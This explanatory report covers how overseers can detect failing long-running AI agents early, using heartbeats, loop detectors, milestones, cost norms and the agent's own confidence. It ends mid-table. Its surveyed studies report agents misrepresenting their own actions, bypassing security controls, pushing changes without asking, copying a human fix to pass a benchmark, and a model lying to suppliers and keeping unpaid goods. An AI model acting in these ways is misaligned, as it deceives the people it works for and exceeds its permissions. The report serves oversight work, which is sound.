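# Noticing that a long-running AI agent is failing before the outcome is known

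## What an overseer can see before the outcome arrives

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, repeatedly calling a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Agents now work for hours or days, and the overseer, the person or team responsible for them, often learns only much later whether the work was any good. Failure detection means trying to find out sooner, from what the agent has done so far. In Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, researchers from companies, universities and civil society describe automated systems that monitor an agent as it works, flag abnormal behaviour, and halt the agent or call in a person.

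Suppose a company has an agent move its billing records from an old database to a new one, a job of 200 steps. At step 40 the agent misreads the date format, confusing days with months, and all its later work relies on the wrong dates. At step 120 it sends customers their new invoices. If nobody notices until the end, someone has to go back to the state after step 39 and repeat 161 steps, so the job takes 361 steps in total. With an alarm at step 60, the total is 221. With an alarm at step 190, it is 351, and the invoices have already been out for 70 steps. These totals are optimistic because they assume that somebody can find the faulty step, that a saved copy of the earlier state exists, and that the second attempt succeeds. An alarm at step 20 would come before the mistake, so at best it would reflect that jobs of this kind often go wrong.

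A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, which many papers call a trajectory. A *step* is one round of choosing an action, carrying it out and reading the result. The *outcome* is whether the run succeeds or fails. A *monitor* is any rule, model or person that watches runs and can raise an alarm, such as a rule that fires after 50 steps without a changed file, or an engineer with a dashboard. The *prefix* is the part of the run that has happened so far, and a live monitor can use only that part. At step 60, for example, nobody knows that the run will have 200 steps.

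### Why the outcome comes late, or never

Some outcomes take weeks to arrive because the agent has to wait for people and deliveries. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. If it picked a bad supplier on the first day, the evidence arrives with the goods, nearly a month later.

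In other cases the result is available but checking it takes a lot of work. Software is comparatively easy to check, because tests can catch many faults within minutes. A contract review or a data analysis needs an expert to go through it, and a careful check can take a good part of the time needed to do the work itself. For some work, the ground truth never becomes known. A firm that follows an agent's advice on which market to enter, for example, will not learn how the other market would have gone. Some runs also have no natural end at which to judge them. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely across many sessions and decide for themselves when to act.

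Agents are doing more work that runs for a long time before its outcome is known. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. By May 2026, 25.6% of individual users had made at least one request in the month that, by a model's rough estimate, would take an experienced person more than eight hours, up from 2.1% some months before. Inside OpenAI, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile the figure was about 71 hours, which requires several agents at once and is more than anyone can read as it happens. Single projects can also run for days. In *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*, the technology reporter Yu Yang (2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days without a break to build a prototype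 operating system.

According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, people who use agents for long tasks often have to choose between waiting for a report at the end and approving every step. A working monitor would give them an option in between.

### Four questions that look alike

"Is something wrong?" can mean at least four things, and a monitor built for one of them may be useless for another.

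In the billing example, the overseer asks whether this run will fail. They have to answer from the run itself, and they use the answer to decide whether to let it go on, pause it, or start again.

An overseer can use past attempts to judge how hard a task is before a new run starts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two repair tasks from Django, a software framework for building websites, which the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. That record shows which task the agent is likely to fail next time, but it doesn't help identify the one attempt in ten that goes against the trend. Knowing that a task is hard helps an overseer decide which model to use, how much computing time to set aside, or whether to try the task at all,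 but it is a poor reason to stop a particular run that may be going well.

Whether the whole system is getting worse is a question about many runs over weeks. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) summarised Anthropic's account of why users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had complained for two months about falling quality. Anthropic traced the trouble to three faults in the harness, the software that surrounds the model and feeds it its context, rather than to the models themselves. One was a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive. In any single session that could look like bad luck, so an overseer has to compare many sessions from before and after the change to see that something broke.

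*Is the agent doing something it should not?* is a question about conduct, and a successful outcome does not settle it.

### A finished task can still be a failure

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected the best evidence so far on that last question from the user's side in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They define a delegation failure as a case in which an agent acting for a user departs from what the user expected about how the work should be done. This includes solving a problem in an unacceptable way, but not failing to solve it for lack of ability.

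One of their scenarios, which a model wrote from real reports, shows the difference. A user asks a coding agent for a couple of small clean-ups, expecting to review the changes before anything leaves the machine. The agent makes the changes, then uploads them to the shared copy of the project without asking, overwriting a branch the user had been keeping clean for review. The clean-ups are done, but the user has to spend time undoing the upload. In another scenario, the outcome is misleading. An agent working on a benchmark bug searches the project's stored history, finds the repair a human made later, and copies it almost word for word, and the benchmark marks the bug as solved.

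The researchers gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated between January 2025 and June 2026. They built their categories by hand from 120 posts that described failures, then used a language model to look for categories they had missed. A model then labeled the whole collection, identifying 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted these failures into 23 types and seven groups.

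| Group | Share of reports | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | running on without progress (15.4%), wasting resources (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed plan (11.5%), making a bad plan (1.8%), failing to adapt when circumstances change (0.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | false accounts of its own actions (10.3%), of its environment (3.2%), of its tools (3.1%), of its references (0.8%) |
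| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | doing work outside the task (7.5%), not asking before a consequential action (4.2%), bypassing security controls (1.3%), asking needlessly (1.2%), leaving its assigned role (0.8%), delegating too much to sub-agents (0.6%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | overconfidence (3.6%), giving in to the user against the evidence (1.4%), flattery and excess apology (1.3%), grading its own work too kindly (0.5%) |
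| Exposure of information | 2.5% | a single type |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | a single type: passing the check while missing the point |

These shares measure how often people post about each failure, not how often it happens. When Mittal and colleagues showed scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked which failures they had met, the resulting ranking was almost uncorrelated with the one from Reddit (rank correlation 0.03). Users also didn't reliably recall failures without prompting. Of the 16 asked about flattery and excess apology, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked earlier to recall a failure. In a check against human readers, about 95% of the labelling model's labels were right, but it missed roughly a third of what the humans found.

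The most important finding for an overseer is that users rated the more serious types of failure as harder to notice. Across the 23 types, the rank correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61. Bypassing security controls was rated the most serious, at 4.24 on a five-point scale. Some of this pattern may reflect imagination rather than experience, because people who had never encountered a failure tended to rate it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had, and few had encountered the rare, alarming ones. Each type also had only 14 to 17 raters. Still, the direction makes sense, because flattery appears on the screen, while a changed file permission is recorded in a log that the user may never open.

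### Measuring a monitor on ten runs

Suppose a monitor gives each run a risk score between 0 and 1 after every step and raises an alarm once the score reaches 0.60. The table lists ten invented runs, sorted by highest score. Run A is the billing job.

| Run | Outcome | Highest score | First alarm at step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failure | 0.91 | 60 | 200 |
| B | success | 0.84 | 90 | 140 |
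| C | failure | 0.78 | 150 | 180 |
| D | failure | 0.66 | 110 | 120 |
| E | success | 0.62 | 70 | 100 |
| F | success | 0.41 | none | 130 |
| G | failure | 0.35 | none | 160 |
| H | success | 0.30 | none | 90 |
| I | success | 0.22 | none | 110 |
| J | success | 0.10 | none | 80 |

*Recall* is the share of failing runs on which the monitor raises an alarm. Four runs failed and the monitor caught three of them (A, C and D), so recall is 75%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of successful runs on which the monitor raises an alarm. It did so on two of the six successful runs (B and E), so the rate is 33%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, which is three of five, or 60%.

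*Lead time* is the number of steps from the first alarm to the end of a failing run. It is 140 for A, 30 for C and 10 for D. All three alarms count equally toward recall, though the one on D came when the run was nearly over.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Pairing every failure with every success gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, and AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the failure has the higher score. Run A scores higher in all six of its pairs, C and D in five each (both score lower than B), and G in three, so AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79.

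AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, but the other measures do. Raising the threshold to 0.85 eliminates the false alarms but leaves A as the only failure caught. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all four failures but also triggers alarms on half the successes. AUROC does depend on which runs go into the pairs. For the two Django tasks, a "monitor" that only looks up each task's failure rate scores 0.90 across all 20 runs but exactly 0.50 among the runs of either task.

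A monitor's precision depends on how often the agent fails. In the table, 40% of runs fail. Suppose a better agent fails on only 4%, while the monitor's recall and false alarm rate stay the same. Out of 1,000 runs, 40 would fail, and the monitor would catch 30 of them. It would also raise an alarm on 320 of the 960 successful runs, so only about one alarm in twelve would be right. The people who answer its alarms would probably stop trusting it, even though the monitor is no worse than before.

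All of these figures also depend on how the "outcome" column defines success. Suppose B is the run in which the agent uploaded its changes without asking. The code works, so the table lists B as a success and the alarm as false. An overseer who cares about conduct would count B as a failure. Recall and precision would then both rise to 80%, and the false alarm rate would fall to 20%, without any change to the monitor.

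### The order of the choices

An overseer first has to decide whether the concern is this run, the difficulty of the task, the health of the system or the agent's conduct. That choice determines which runs to compare and what counts as a failure. Before anyone looks at scores, the overseer should write down the definition of failure and a plan for getting a trustworthy verdict on at least some runs. Without any verdicts, the overseer cannot tell which alarms are correct.

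The overseer then decides how much monitoring the job warrants, since monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Partnership on AI lists three factors to weigh: the stakes, whether the agent's actions can be undone, and what its tools and memory allow it to do. In the billing job, copying records into a test database is easy to reverse but sending invoices is not, so the most important check belongs just before step 120.

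Logging has to be in place before the first step, because data that was never recorded can't be recovered later. It makes sense to choose signals and test them on past runs only after that. The overseer should decide how to respond to an alarm before setting the threshold. If an engineer only looks at the log after an alarm, a false one takes a few minutes to check, and the overseer can tolerate many. But a false alarm that stops the run can turn a success into a failure, so the threshold then has to be much stricter.

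## Health and progress metrics for a single run

An agent can keep running without making progress. The simplest signs of this come from the log and from whatever the agent is working on, and a few lines of code can compute them without a second model.

An ordinary health check tests whether the agent's process responds. An agent can pass this check even if it has spent six hours waiting for a tool call that will never return. Vasquez (2026), in *Your AI agent didn't crash — it just silently stopped*, recommends a *heartbeat*, a short message that the agent's program sends to an outside timer after each cycle of work. If the message is late, the timer raises an alarm. Vasquez is an AI agent, and the post advertises the monitoring service it runs, but engineers already use the same technique for backups and other scheduled jobs.

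The message has to come at the end of each cycle, after the work, because a message at the start shows only that the agent began. In the billing job, a cycle might be one batch of records that normally takes ten minutes, with an alarm after twenty minutes without a message. If a batch ends in an error, the program can report it at once instead of waiting for the alarm.

Whether a heartbeat reveals a failure also depends on which cycle triggers it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had AI models run a simulated vending machine business. In one run, OpenAI's o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. A heartbeat sent after every simulated day would have stopped, while one sent after every reply would have continued and made the run look healthy.

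### Loops and error streaks

An agent can also complete its cycles on time but do the same useless thing in each one. OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, checks for this by default. It looks for five patterns in the steps since the user's last message and can halt the run when it finds one.

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action brings the same result | 4 times |
| The same action brings an error | 3 times |
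| The agent sends messages without user input or progress | 3 in a row |
| Two action-and-result pairs alternate | 6 cycles |
| The model reports that its context window is full | repeatedly |

A loop detector's results depend heavily on what it counts as a repeat. OpenHands ignores timestamps and ID numbers but compares the agent's stated reasoning along with the command, so it would miss an agent that repeats one command but words its reasoning differently each time. *loop_detection.go*, a file in the open-source coding agent Crush, has a rule that fires when the same tool call appears more than five times in the last ten steps. This rule catches repeats with other work in between, but it misses two calls in strict alternation because each appears only five times. The example in Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* triggers on the third identical call in a row.

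Some repetition is harmless. If the billing agent checks every minute whether a long export has finished, it may get the same answer ten times while working correctly. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, lets them choose which inputs to compare and override the response to repeated calls for tools that repeat harmlessly. A sample configuration from OpenRouter records a loop at two repeats, runs the next turn on a stronger model at three, blocks the call at five and stops the agent at eight.

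Errors are more informative when the log pairs each action with its result. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) did this for 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents, using fixed text rules to sort every step into one of 13 categories, such as a clean edit, an edit that caused a syntax error, or a test that passed. On one Django bug with a one-line fix, two agents took almost the same number of steps, 37 and 36. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and succeeded. The agent using GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

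A streak of errors doesn't always end in failure, however. Two agents working on a bug in the astronomy library Astropy each took 32 steps and went through a series of failed edits. The one using Kimi K2 had explored the code first and eventually got a test to pass, while the one using GPT-4 had started editing at step 1 and never recovered. A limit on consecutive errors could have stopped both. Comparing the error messages may help, since a new error after each attempt can mean that the agent has fixed the previous one.

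In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 40 of 47 failed coding runs produced an explicit failure signal after the agent's first edit. The other seven failed silently, usually by submitting a repair that did not solve the problem. The step that decided the outcome came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. Successful agents run into errors too, but the set contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

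### Milestones, tests and changes in the environment

Counting errors reveals problems in a run but doesn't measure how much of the job is done. To measure progress, an overseer can define *milestones*, intermediate states that a successful run should reach and that a program can check. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate vending machines, cites progress rates as one way to supplement final results, which reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

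In the billing job, the milestones might be that the new tables exist, every record has arrived, the totals agree, and the draft invoices are ready. A program should check them in the database itself, since agents sometimes misreport their own work. After the agent confuses days with months at step 40, the record count still matches because no record is missing. The total billed in March probably does not match, so comparing monthly totals would expose the mistake long before the invoices go out at step 120.

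Past runs can supply a deadline for each milestone. If 95% of successful runs had copied all the records by step 90, a run that hasn't done so by then is worth checking.

An overseer can also track progress by rerunning a fixed set of tests that someone other than the agent wrote, every 20 steps, and watching whether the number of passes rises. Tests that the agent wrote are weaker evidence. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 bugs that needed only small repairs but that none of the 19 agents fixed. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten, and its repairs passed its own tests, so it would have met nearly every milestone an overseer might have set. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution every time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The agent changed four files that control the display, but the correct repair was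 three lines in the code that saves the figure.

Finally, an overseer can count changes in the environment, such as edited files, new database rows or money spent. An agent that changes nothing for fifty steps may have stalled, or it may be reading. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents). One using Claude Opus 4.5 waited until step 9.4 on average and solved most of its tasks, while one using Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately and solved 15%. Agents that spent more of their steps on testing also tended to do better, though one solved 78% of its tasks with almost no testing.

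Early editing helps to tell weak agents from strong ones, which is useful for choosing an agent but not for deciding which of its runs to stop. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag agents that start editing too soon, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. Each of the six agents they examined more closely began editing at about the same point on simple and complex tasks. If an agent always starts editing early, the monitor will flag all its runs, including the successful ones.

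### Time and cost against the norm

A run is worth checking if it uses far more time or tokens than the same agent usually needs for the same kind of task. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year of running a vending machine costs $104 in fees with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $810 with its GPT-6 Astra. A single limit of $400 would flag every normal Astra run and miss almost every runaway Sol run.

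Suppose an overseer has the logs of 1,000 past runs by one agent. Of these, 700 succeeded and 300 failed. Only 35 of the successes passed step 100, compared with 150 of the failures. Since 150 of the 185 runs that passed step 100 failed, a new run that passes step 100 has an 81% chance of failing, up from 30% at the start. An alarm at step 100 needs only a step counter, yet it would catch 50% of the failures (its recall) and go off in only 5% of the successful runs (its false alarm rate).

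But the long runs may simply belong to hard tasks. Here is one way the same 1,000 runs could divide:

| Tasks | Runs | Failed | Still going at step 100 | Failed among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 704 | 60 (9%) | 0 | none |
| Hard | 296 | 240 (81%) | 185 | 150 (81%) |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 185 | 150 (81%) |

On the hard tasks, 81% of all runs fail, and so do 81% of the runs that reach step 100. The step counter therefore adds nothing to what the overseer could have known before the run began. Restarting the run would mean another attempt at the same task, with the same 81% chance of failure.

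All 19 agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data attempted the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. Each agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by between 14.0% and 111.9%. Majgaonkar and colleagues' *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) had earlier found gaps of 12.6% to 82.5% for three agents. However, every agent also took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents could solve.

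Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The relation often reversed, with successful runs longer than failed ones on 263 of the tasks (63%). Across all 416, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

This doesn't mean that a long run is a good sign. Comparing runs within one agent mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Comparing agents on one task mixes strong agents with weak ones, and strong agents may take more steps because they read and test more. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so the data cannot show how length relates to success when the task and the model are both fixed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied that case with repeated attempts. Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using length alone to detect failure. A cost limit still makes sense as a budget,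 since a run at five times the normal cost is expensive even if it succeeds.

### What declines before a simulated business collapses

Business simulations track an agent's accounts throughout a run, so an overseer can look back and see which figures fell before the run went wrong. In the original Vending-Bench, each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and keep its vending machine full. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, but sold nothing in its worst run.

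Tool use, sales and net worth all declined. After a good start, o3-mini spent long periods doing little but waiting for the next day. Its net worth fell at around day 150, during a period of low activity. The decline in average tool use across runs is weaker evidence, because much of it reflects runs ending and leaving fewer in the average.

An agent can also stay busy while its business fails. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock only once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money without sending the goods. It then emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. A count of its emails would have made the agent look hard-working. A falling bank balance, meanwhile, doesn't always mean that an agent is failing. In Sonnet's most valuable run, much of the money was tied up in stock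 and the agent ended with no more cash than the $500 it started with, so an alarm based on its balance could have stopped the run early.

Many of the failures began when the agent treated an order as delivered on the morning it was due. It tried to stock the machine, got an error because the goods were still on their way, and then pursued a tangent instead of checking again later. In these cases, the tool error could have served as a warning before the damage appeared in the accounts.

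The evidence does not support full memory as the sole cause of the agents' failures. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which memory filled with the average day on which sales stopped for nine models, and found a correlation of only 0.167. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before its memory filled. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse than agents with less. Nine averages are too few to rule out a contribution from memory, and they can't show whether agents lose track of their instructions as the context grows. The daily fee wasn't to blame for GPT-4o mini's failures either, since removing it did not increase sales and the agent often just waited for the next day.

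A stalled run could also recover. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it found that its goods had arrived, restocked the machine and made some sales.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* covers a full simulated year, adds suppliers who may cheat or go out of business, and scores agents on their final bank balance. In November 2026, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* reported balances of $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon, $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, and $9,628 for Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked twelfth. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of decline.

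Fable 5.2 ordered in small quantities, missed the wholesale discounts and bargained weakly, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. A heartbeat or loop detector would not catch this, and it would also be hard to see in a count of tool calls, but comparing the price of each item with past runs could reveal it within the first few orders. A high balance doesn't show that an agent behaved well, either. GPT-6 Sol's balance averaged $14,428, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for.

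With real businesses, the running accounts can be even harder to interpret. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models devise their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses listed were losing money and ten had yet to make a sale. The smallest loss, $18, was at a business with no sales, while one with four sales had lost $177. At this stage, ranking them by profit mostly puts those that have spent the least at the top. Sales might be a better early sign of later profits, but only a formal test could show that.

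## The agent's own confidence as a warning

Besides checking the log and whatever the agent is working on, an overseer can ask the agent how sure it is, or read the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. If the billing agent had rated its reading of the date format at 55 out of 100, somebody could have checked that reading at step 40.

### Three kinds of signal

*Stated confidence* is a number, usually from 0 to 100, that the agent writes next to an action or an answer. Asking for it takes almost no extra compute and works with any model.

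*Token-probability measures* use the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log probability of those tokens. For four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1.92. If all four probabilities were 0.9, it would be 1.11. *Entropy* also accounts for the tokens the model did not choose. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more candidates. Users of many commercial models cannot see these numbers, and probes that read a model's internal states need even deeper access.

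*Agreement* means running the same task several times and comparing the answers or actions. It cannot serve as an early warning because the overseer has nothing to compare until the other attempts have finished. Running eight attempts also costs eight times as much as running one. A possible shortcut is to pause a run and resample only the next action. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tried this with GPT-4o mini on airline customer-service tasks and got an AUROC of 0.588 at best. Agreement can also mislead once all the runs have finished, since a coding agent may return the same wrong repair every time, which *Confident and Wrong* (2026) calls "reliable-but-invalid".

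Stated confidence and token probabilities give one value per step, so the overseer has to combine them into a score for the run. The usual choices are the average, the lowest or highest value so far, the latest value, or the average of the latest few. The method of combining them can matter more than the choice of signal. When Bouchard and Chauhan scored finished telecom support runs by Qwen3.5-9B, one token-probability measure reached an AUROC of 0.73 as an average over all steps and 0.23 using the first step alone. Those two numbers come from few runs, but across five models and four sets of tasks, 91 of 240 token-probability results were worse than guessing.

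### Strong at the end, weak before it

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested how early such signals become useful. They used five open-weight models with between 27 billion and one trillion parameters. The agents could search the web and read pages, making up to 80 tool calls per run. They answered 200 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online; 289 from its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Each model attempted every question eight times, for a total of about 26,000 runs.

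The last confidence the agent stated in a run separated right answers from wrong ones well. Its AUROC averaged 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. For two of the models, Li and colleagues also calculated agreement among all eight attempts, which did worse except on Humanity's Last Exam.

None of the signals predicted failure reliably before the end of a run. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and at 90% of the run none had reached 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

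An alarm built on these numbers would be hard to use. On average, 62% of runs failed. Flagging every run with confidence below 90 at the halfway point caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, which implies that nearly nine in ten successful runs were flagged too. The same threshold at the end of the run caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs failed. It flagged roughly one in six successful runs.

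The way Li and colleagues asked for confidence could explain some of its weakness as a signal. In their main prompt, they asked how likely the current step was to turn up useful information, rather than whether the run would succeed. They therefore tried two other prompts about the final answer, on one model and two benchmarks. Confidence was still a weak signal early in the run and a strong one at the end.

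An overseer also can't know when a run is halfway done until it has ended. Sorting runs by the fraction completed is therefore a form of look-ahead leakage, meaning that the test uses information from the future. Li and colleagues also excluded runs of fewer than 11 steps from this analysis. A live monitor that checked every run at step 20 would mix nearly finished runs with ones that had barely begun, and its AUROC could be higher or lower than theirs. The final confidence is available live, but it arrives with the answer, so it gives no advance warning. It can keep someone from relying on a bad answer, but by then the agent has already done the work of producing it.

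### Agents that change direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to *path switching*, in which an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to name a headmaster from the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | What the agent did | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | searched for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70 |
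| 2 | reworded that search | 65 |
| 3 | switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60 |
| 4 | switched again, combining the Nobel and ambassador clues | 55 |
| 5 | opened a page on Francis L. Bartels | 85 |
| 6 | checked the school's Nobel laureates | 90 |
| 7 | confirmed the answer | 95 |

An alarm for confidence below 60 would have gone off at step 4, during the search that led to the right man. The earlier scores were for searches the agent was going to abandon anyway.

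Such switches are common. Li and colleagues looked for phrases like "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The true figures are probably higher, since the phrase search caught about 76% of the switches that human readers marked. Just before the last switch in a run, the agent's confidence was almost unrelated to whether the answer would be right (a rank correlation below 0.15). Five steps after that switch, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

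Hard questions might cause both the switching and the poor signal. To test this, Li and colleagues split one model's BrowseComp questions into three groups by how many of its eight attempts had succeeded. The model switched in more runs on hard questions (95%) than on easy ones (64%). But in all three groups, AUROC was near chance just before the last switch, at 0.49 to 0.57, and rose to 0.74 to 0.82 five steps later. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern.

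Path switching may not fully explain it either. Five steps after its last switch, the agent is also closer to the end of the run, and its confidence might become more informative simply because it now has a candidate answer to check against the clues. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. On TerminalBench, where agents do coding tasks at a command line, the AUROC of confidence halfway through the run was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models, and only half the runs contained a switch. Li and colleagues suggest that early confidence stays relevant there because changes to files make it hard to change direction. But on Humanity's Last Exam, even fewer runs contained a switch (37%), and early confidence was still a weak predictor.

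### Recognising a hard task

Li and colleagues computed AUROC within each benchmark, over runs of many different questions. This is *pooled AUROC*, which can be high even if a signal only tracks how hard each question is, as it was for the failure-rate lookup on the two Django tasks. *Within-task AUROC* compares only attempts at the same task.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured both while training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its chance of success at every step of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The training reward for each stated confidence was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and *Y* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.79, while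 stating 0.9 gives 0.43.

Over the first three steps, pooled AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the training version. Within-task AUROC started at 0.61 and showed no clear improvement. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a task would fail. In a second game, TextWorld, within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, so agents may be able to learn this skill in some settings.

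Confidence can also seem to predict failure when it only tracks the step number, since failed runs tend to be longer. In recorded runs from three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, while the trained confidence scored 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, likewise found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a step counter in runs of up to 50 steps by four models. Anyone selling a confidence monitor should have to show that it consistently beats a step counter.

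Accurate confidence about each step also doesn't guarantee accurate confidence about the whole run, as Lin and colleagues point out. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps per run, reports 95% confidence in each, and gets 95% of them right. The share of its runs without errors still depends on how the errors are distributed. It is 36% if the errors are independent, 95% if they all fall in the same runs, and zero if every run contains exactly one.

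### Retrying after a doubtful answer

Since confidence is most informative at the end, an overseer can let the agent finish and start again if its final confidence is low. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with up to ten attempts per question, telling the agent on each retry to avoid its earlier low-confidence answers. On BrowseComp, the model gpt-oss-120b got 33.8% of questions right on a single attempt. With retries it got 54.5%, using 3.9 attempts on average, compared with 47.5% for a majority vote over ten attempts. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 29.5% to 41.8%, using 5.7 attempts on average, compared with 36.7% for the vote. At least one of ten attempts by gpt-oss-120b was right on 70.3% of the questions, so there was still room for improvement.

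Li and colleagues compared retrying after a run is complete with pausing the agent during the run to reflect and replan whenever its confidence drops below 80. For two models on all three benchmarks, retrying after completion gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, counting those spent on reflection and retries.

That result covers only one kind of intervention, triggered by a weak signal, and a better trigger might change it. In a small test on BrowseComp, Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, read the unfinished runs of GLM-4.7 and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, GLM-5.1 had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1.

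Retrying also suits research questions because an abandoned search does no harm. But in the billing job, the overseer would have to ask the agent how confident it is before the invoices go out.

### Predictions before, during and after the work

An agent's stated confidence is usually much higher than its chance of being right. In Ou and colleagues' tests, answers with a stated confidence of 90 to 94 were right at most 53% of the time, and answers below 70 were almost never right. A rule that retries low-confidence answers can still work if the scores rank answers correctly and someone sets the threshold using past runs.

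Agents are already overconfident before they start a task. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) showed three models descriptions of command-line tasks and asked each to estimate its chance of success. On two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Both models gave themselves an 88% chance on one task that involved a web login. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

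In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second copy of the agent's model make predictions about 100 difficult software tasks, first from the unfinished run and then from the finished repair.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
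| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

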